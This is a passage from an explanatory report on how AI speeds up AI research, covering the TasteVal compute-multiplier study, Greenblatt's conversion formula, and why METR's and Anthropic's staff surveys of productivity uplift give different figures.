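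### When AI saves compute

Compute is less of a bottleneck if AI helps researchers learn more from each experiment. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests this by measuring how much compute AI models need to reach the same result as a human expert.

Models worked on eight open-ended research problems, such as selecting training data or adapting a trained model to a new purpose. The model being tested described experiments and drew conclusions from the results, while a separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code. This prevented a model from scoring well just by being a better programmer. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100, an Nvidia AI chip.

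At least two of 24 recruited experts tried each problem under the same conditions, without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. The best human attempt was the baseline. If that expert needed 40 hours to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model had a compute multiplier of 2x.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, at 2.3x (95% confidence interval 1.15x to 4.37x). The multiplier of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. A typical attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282, while one by an expert cost $9,123 including salary.

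In Greenblatt's formula, this gain belongs in the compute term. If a laboratory got 2.3 times as much out of every experiment, research effort would rise by a factor of 2.3^0.45, or 1.45x, even if its staff worked no faster. Adding the example laboratory's labor multiplier of 2.0x would bring algorithmic progress to 1.46 × 1.45 = 2.13x and overall progress to 1.75x, about the same as a labor multiplier of 4x alone. Saving compute would also raise any ceiling on how much research could speed up. At an elasticity of 0.5, the maximum speedup would rise from 2.22x to 5.1x.

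The example researcher gets no such benefit because AI speeds up only their coding, so the results for their laboratory remain 1.46x and 1.31x. An estimate for a real company can easily count compute savings twice. Greenblatt's serial labor multiplier is how much faster staff would have to work to make up for losing AI altogether, so a careful estimate of it already includes any compute that AI saves. With a hard ceiling, the multiplier might not exist, because no increase in speed could replace the lost compute.

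A real laboratory would probably gain less than 2.3x from better experiments currently. The problems in TasteVal had fast, reliable scoring and needed only one chip. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, two models' multipliers fell by roughly half, although the drop wasn't statistically significant. The experts had not worked under that restriction, which put the models at a disadvantage in the comparison. The test also didn't cover choosing which problems to work on. None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a fundamentally new component.

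The three-month doubling time may also exaggerate how quickly research taste is improving. When models are compared by final score, regardless of compute used, performance doubled only every 14.6 months and showed no acceleration. A small lead in score can count as a large compute saving if the expert spent many hours on the last small improvement.

More thinking may replace some experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn had an older model, Claude Opus 5.0, keep reasoning between experiments instead of waiting for results. This made it an estimated 1.38 times as compute-efficient but cost 53% more. The confidence interval runs from 0.86x to 2.18x, so there may have been no gain. If the effect were confirmed, it would be direct evidence that AI labor can make up for scarce chips.

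Jaffe and Sherburn assumed that the trend continues and carries over to research at leading companies, and put their estimates into the AI Futures Project's model from before the November update. The model's estimated chance that improvements in research taste alone would keep accelerating progress rose from 51% to 88%, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast.

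## Why published figures for the same work differ

A laboratory could truthfully describe the example researcher's gain from AI with any of these eight figures:

| Figure | What it measures | Calculation | Assumption it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | Time saved on coding | 1 − 5/20 hours | The researcher writes 4 times as much code per hour |
| 4x | Coding speedup | 20/5 hours | None |
| 1.6x | Uplift on old tasks | 40/25 hours | Coding took half of the week, and AI doesn't help with the rest |
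| 2.0x | Uplift in value | √4 | The elasticity between code and other work is 1 |
| 2.5x | Uplift on new tasks | 100/40 hours | None |
| 5.7x | Parallel labor multiplier | 2.0^(1/0.4) | All staff gain as much, and the parallelization exponent is 0.4 |
| 1.46x | Speedup of algorithmic progress | 2.0^0.55 | The labor exponent is 0.55, and compute is fixed |
| 1.31x | Speedup of overall progress | 2/3 × 1.46 + 1/3 | Algorithms account for two thirds of progress |

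The largest multiplier is more than four times the smallest, although the researcher's work is the same in every row. Anthropic's 8x for code and its figure below 2x for overall progress differ by about as much, so the gap between them doesn't show that either is wrong. But most published figures also rely on people's guesses about their own work, and differences in definition don't account for errors in those guesses.

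### One researcher's answers to different questions

Chan and colleagues recommend that AI companies survey their staff regularly, and suggest several questions. The example researcher could answer them accurately and still seem to report very different gains:

- Asked for the percentage speed-up on coding, they could answer 300%, the increase in code per hour, or 75%, the reduction in time.
- Asked how many hours a week AI saves them on coding, they could answer 15, based on the code they used to write, or 60, based on the code they write now.
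- Asked how much AI speeds up AI progress, they would have to answer 31%, and could get there only by making assumptions about the whole laboratory.

Another suggested question is how far AI could replace a newly hired junior researcher. AI can provide a large speedup and still be largely unable to replace one. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of about 4x from Claude Mythos Preview, yet only one of 18 staff in a separate survey thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer.

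Chan and colleagues also warn that people's standards shift. Staff may overrate a tool because it is new, then underrate it once they are used to it. If AI takes over a task completely, staff may stop thinking of that task as part of their job and leave it out of their answers.

### METR's survey of 349 technical workers

METR asked the same people about both speed and value, which makes its survey of February to April 2026 the best available evidence on how much the wording matters. It asked four main questions about the effect of AI:

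- Speed: how much longer would their tasks have taken without AI?
- Months: how many months would they have needed without AI to "deliver equally valuable work" to last month's?
- Copies: if their team had to replace them with people who had the same skills and knowledge but no AI, how many would it need to hire?
- Share of value: what fraction of the value of their work would they have produced without AI?

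The example researcher's correct answers would be 2.5x, two months, at least two copies and one half. METR's respondents gave a median of 3x for speed and medians between 1.4x and 2x for the other three questions, with the fraction converted to a multiplier.

METR expected the speed answers to be higher because of Cadillac tasks. It was more surprised by the differences among the three questions about value. Someone who answers "two months" should also say that they would have produced half as much value without AI, but METR found that the two sets of answers differed meaningfully. It also expected people to name more copies than months (at a parallelization exponent of 0.7, for instance, two months would correspond to 2.7 copies), but the answers didn't clearly show this pattern.

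These discrepancies can't come from differences in people, AI tools or time periods, because the same respondents answered about the same work. The three medians for value differ by a factor of up to 1.4, even though two of the questions were supposed to have equivalent answers. Individual answers to the three questions were moderately correlated, but this may overstate their consistency, because respondents could have guessed that METR would compare their answers and adjusted them to match.

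METR recruited people through GitHub, academic directories, X, its own staff and their professional networks, so the sample was far from random. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, though the rate was much higher among METR staff and their contacts. Those who finished the long survey may have thought unusually hard about AI or had unusual views of it. METR paid about 70% of participants an average of $200 each.

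The respondents included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. On average, they had programmed for 12 years and used coding agents for 7 months. Half regularly used Claude Code.

METR gave each response points for signs of poor data, such as answers that contradicted each other, and removed 10 of the 359 responses. Only about a third of respondents had no such signs. The most common problem by far was a breakdown of working time that added up to 150% of the week or more. Filtering the data more or less strictly hardly changes most of METR's main results, but it can change the 3x median for speed.

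### Signs that respondents overestimated value

METR checked the seven respondents who had reported gains in value of 10x or more on at least two questions, and couldn't confirm such a gain for any of them.

METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. METR suggests that its staff may have corrected, or overcorrected, for overestimation because they know that developers in its early-2025 trial overestimated their speedup. Their work may also suit AI less, or leave them less room to switch to tasks where AI helps most. METR weakly favors the first explanation. Under that explanation, people outside METR would report smaller gains if they were equally aware of the error.

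Respondents also estimated that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025. METR notes that this roughly matches the speedup that developers in its early-2025 trial believed they had gained, but the trial measured a slowdown, to 0.84x. This shows that self-reports can agree with each other without being accurate, though it doesn't prove that the survey's respondents were wrong, because the two groups did different work.

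Surveys have generally produced higher estimates than experiments. The gap is hard to interpret because most of the experiments took place in 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys in 2025 or later, when AI was much more capable. According to METR, its early-2025 trial is the only study that collected both survey and experimental data on the same people, using the same measure.

### Anthropic's survey of August 2025

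Reported productivity gains varied widely between people in Anthropic's 2025 survey. The average was 50%, but 14% of the 132 engineers and researchers who took part said Claude had more than doubled their productivity. Anthropic recruited participants through internal channels and by approaching staff directly. The best models available to them at the time were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.

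In the survey, staff also reported that Claude slightly reduced the time they spent on almost every kind of task and considerably increased how much they produced. A report based only on hours would have made Claude look much less useful. The answers about time also fell into two clusters, because some people spent significantly more time on tasks when they used Claude. Some of these people had to clean up its code, while others kept working on problems they would previously have abandoned.

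The 50% gain seems to cover everything people produced with Claude, including work they would not otherwise have done. Staff used Claude in 59% of their work and estimated that 27% of this assisted work would not have happened without it, which implies that about 16% of all their work was new. If these shares refer to output, production of the remaining work was 1.5 × 0.84 = 1.26 times its level without Claude. The gain from the same survey is therefore either 50% or about 26%, depending on whether the new work is counted.

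### Two descriptions of one poll

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 staff about Claude Mythos Preview. The company has described the result of about 4x in two documents, with different wording:

| | System card, April 2026 | *When AI builds itself* |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | Technical staff | Employees from across research teams |
| Quantity | Productivity uplift | Output |
| Tasks | Not specified | Projects they would have worked on regardless |
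| Baseline | "Zero AI assistance" | No access to any AI models |
| Average | Geometric mean | Median |
| Anthropic's view | Consistent with its own experience | Plausible, but the true uplift was probably somewhat lower |

If people are as likely to answer 8x as 2x, the median and geometric mean of their answers can both be about 4x, but the arithmetic mean will be higher. It would be about 5.1x if the answers follow a lognormal distribution and typically differ from 4x by a factor of 2.

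The difference in tasks matters more. A reader of Anthropic's system card could take the 4x to include dashboards and other work that staff would never have done by hand. The essay excludes such projects, but staff could still have counted extra work within a project, such as ten additional charts for an analysis they would have done anyway. METR guesses that people answering Anthropic's surveys think about how long their current tasks would take without AI, which would lead them to overestimate their productivity gain.

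Anthropic acknowledges in the essay that many respondents may not have thought carefully about the exact question or about possible biases. They had also used the model for five weeks at most when they answered, because Anthropic first made an early version available for general internal use on February 24. They probably noticed which tasks became faster before they noticed what was now holding up their work.

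### Labor mistaken for progress

People who are asked how much AI speeds up overall progress can also answer with how much it speeds up their own work. This seems to have happened in the AI Futures Project's late-2024 survey of four AI researchers, whose median answer was 1.15x. One of the forecasters thought, based on the researchers' other answers, that at least two of the four had not understood the difference between labor and overall progress.

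If all four had reported the speedup of their labor, Greenblatt's formula would convert the 1.15x to 1.08x for algorithmic progress. The forecasters used an even lower 1.05x for December 2024 in their published scenario. They gave weight to their own judgment, and their scenario used a later baseline that included the AI of 2023 as well as that of 2022. The correction from 1.15x to 1.08x is small because AI was adding little at the time. At 4x, mistaking a labor speedup for a speedup of algorithmic progress would nearly double the estimate, since a labor multiplier of 4x speeds up algorithmic progress by only about 2.1x.

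Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given much lower figures than his staff. In a podcast in February 2026, he estimated that coding models were providing a "total factor" speedup of 15% to 20%, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier, in August 2025. Staff reported a 50% gain that month.

Most of this gap could come from comparing a labor multiplier with a progress multiplier. If Amodei meant overall progress, a labor multiplier of 1.5x would correspond to 1.17x by Greenblatt's formula. A figure of 1.05x would require a true labor multiplier of 1.14x, so staff would have overestimated their gain by a factor of about 1.3. The February figures imply a similar overestimate. Staff had reported a median uplift of 2x from Claude Opus 4.6, while a 15% to 20% speedup of progress corresponds to a labor multiplier of about 1.4x to 1.6x. Amodei was guessing, but errors of this size are plausible,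 since developers in METR's early-2025 trial overestimated their speedup by a factor of about 1.5.

### Comparing Anthropic's figures

Anthropic's main figures differ in almost everything a reader needs to know to compare them:

| Figure | Quantity | Tasks | Baseline | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x, August 2025 | Self-reported output | All work, apparently including new work | Work without Claude | Average of 132 answers |
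| 1.67x, 2025 | Merged pull requests per engineer per day | Merged code | Before the adoption of Claude Code | Average per engineer |
| About 4x, March 2026 | Self-reported output | Projects staff would have worked on regardless | No AI | Median and geometric mean of 130 answers |
| 8x, second quarter of 2026 | Lines of code per engineer per day | Merged code | 2024 | Average per contributor |
| Below 2x, April 2026 | Overall progress | All work on AI capabilities | Progress without AI's contribution | Company's own estimate |

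Different definitions are enough to explain why 4x is higher than the figure for overall progress, since Greenblatt's formula converts a 4x labor multiplier to less than 2x overall progress.

They can also explain why 8x is higher than 4x, but in Kwa's Cobb-Douglas calculation, 8 times as much code gives an uplift of only 2.8x. To reach 4x, AI would also have to make all of researchers' other work twice as fast, or faster still if some of the extra code has little value. The 4x is therefore probably too high as a measure of total output, unless AI was already helping a lot with planning, analysis and meetings.

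The rise from 1.5x to 4x mostly reflects real growth rather than a change in definitions. Claude improved a great deal between the two surveys, and code per engineer also rose sharply. The change in wording makes the growth look smaller than it was. On projects that staff would have worked on anyway, the increase was from about 1.26x to 4x.

### From 4x to 1.55x

The largest unexplained gap is between the staff poll and Greenblatt's estimate, in an essay for Redwood Research, that the serial labor multiplier at Anthropic was about 1.55x. Greenblatt thinks that reasonably well-informed Anthropic employees who have thought about the question in some detail would also put it closer to 1.5x than to 4x. A multiplier of 1.55x would speed up algorithmic progress by 1.27x and overall progress by 1.18x.

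Different definitions could account for the whole gap. Suppose AI makes 14% of a researcher's work about 22 times as fast and doesn't help with the rest. If the elasticity is 1, uplift on new tasks is 4x and uplift in value is 1.55x. Staff could then answer 4x if they thought about how long their current tasks would take without AI, and Greenblatt could also be right. They could instead have been thinking of extra staff, and a parallel multiplier of 4x could also be close to Greenblatt's guess.

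However, the essay describes the poll as asking about output on projects that staff would have worked on regardless, which makes both explanations less likely. If staff answered that question as intended, Greenblatt's guess can be right only if they overestimated their output by a factor of about 2.6, well above the factor of 1.5 in METR's trial.

It seems more likely that Anthropic's staff both reported speed instead of value and overestimated it. In METR's survey, the median for speed was 1.5 to 2.1 times the medians for value. If Anthropic's staff were reporting speed, dividing their 4x by this ratio gives an uplift in value of 1.9x to 2.7x. If they also overestimated by a factor of 1.5, the uplift falls to 1.2x to 1.8x, a range that includes Greenblatt's 1.55x. This calculation is rough because neither correction comes from data on Anthropic's staff.

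Differences in samples probably explain much of the remaining gap between Anthropic's poll and METR's survey. Anthropic's staff used a model that most of METR's respondents didn't have, and METR found that people who used AI more or had more experience with it reported larger gains in value. Respondents at startups also reported larger gains. If Anthropic's poll mainly measured speed, its 4x should be compared with METR's 3x for speed, and a better model and more experienced users could account for that difference.

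Random variation between respondents matters less. If answers typically differ from the geometric mean by a factor of 2, a random sample of 130 people gives a result within about 13% of the true average 95% of the time. With 16 people, as in the survey on Claude Opus 4.6, the margin is about 40%. A larger sample wouldn't help if everyone misread the question in the same way.

### What a report should state

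METR mainly recommends that AI companies define the central question more carefully and ask about value instead of speed. It also suggests asking managers or researchers who study productivity, because they already have to judge whether spending on AI is worthwhile and may be less biased than people judging their own work.

Greenblatt similarly wants Anthropic to publish the exact question and how long people spent answering, and to make clear whether the company itself believes the result. If Anthropic considers a survey low-effort or uninformative, he wants it to say so or leave the survey out. Anthropic did publish more about the method of its March poll in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7.

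To make its figure comparable with others, a company would need to report at least:

- the exact question, and whether it concerns time, output, value, added staff or progress;
- whether the tasks include work that people would not have done without AI;
- the baseline, with a date if it allows older AI;
- the AI model people were using, how long they had used it and when they answered;
- how the company chose the respondents, and how many of those it asked responded;
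- the median, the geometric mean and the spread of the answers;
- any formula it used to get from the answers to a claim about progress.

METR and Greenblatt disagree somewhat about whom to ask. METR stresses that a survey needs enough respondents. Greenblatt cares less about a representative sample and would rather hear from employees who fully understand the different kinds of uplift and are interested in forecasting AI. A company could do both by asking everyone a simple question, then interviewing a smaller group in depth to learn how people had understood it. The AI Futures Project's forecaster would also have corrected the 2024 answers less if the researchers had explained how they got from faster labor to faster progress.

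METR and Greenblatt would both like someone to run the same survey at several companies, and Greenblatt would prefer a third party to do it. METR also wants to question the same people again over time to check their predictions. Its median respondent expects AI to raise the value of their work by a factor of 2.5 in March 2027. If the same people then report only 2x, they will have overestimated how quickly AI would become more useful to them. If they report 2.5x, their answers will at least be consistent, though they could still all be too high.
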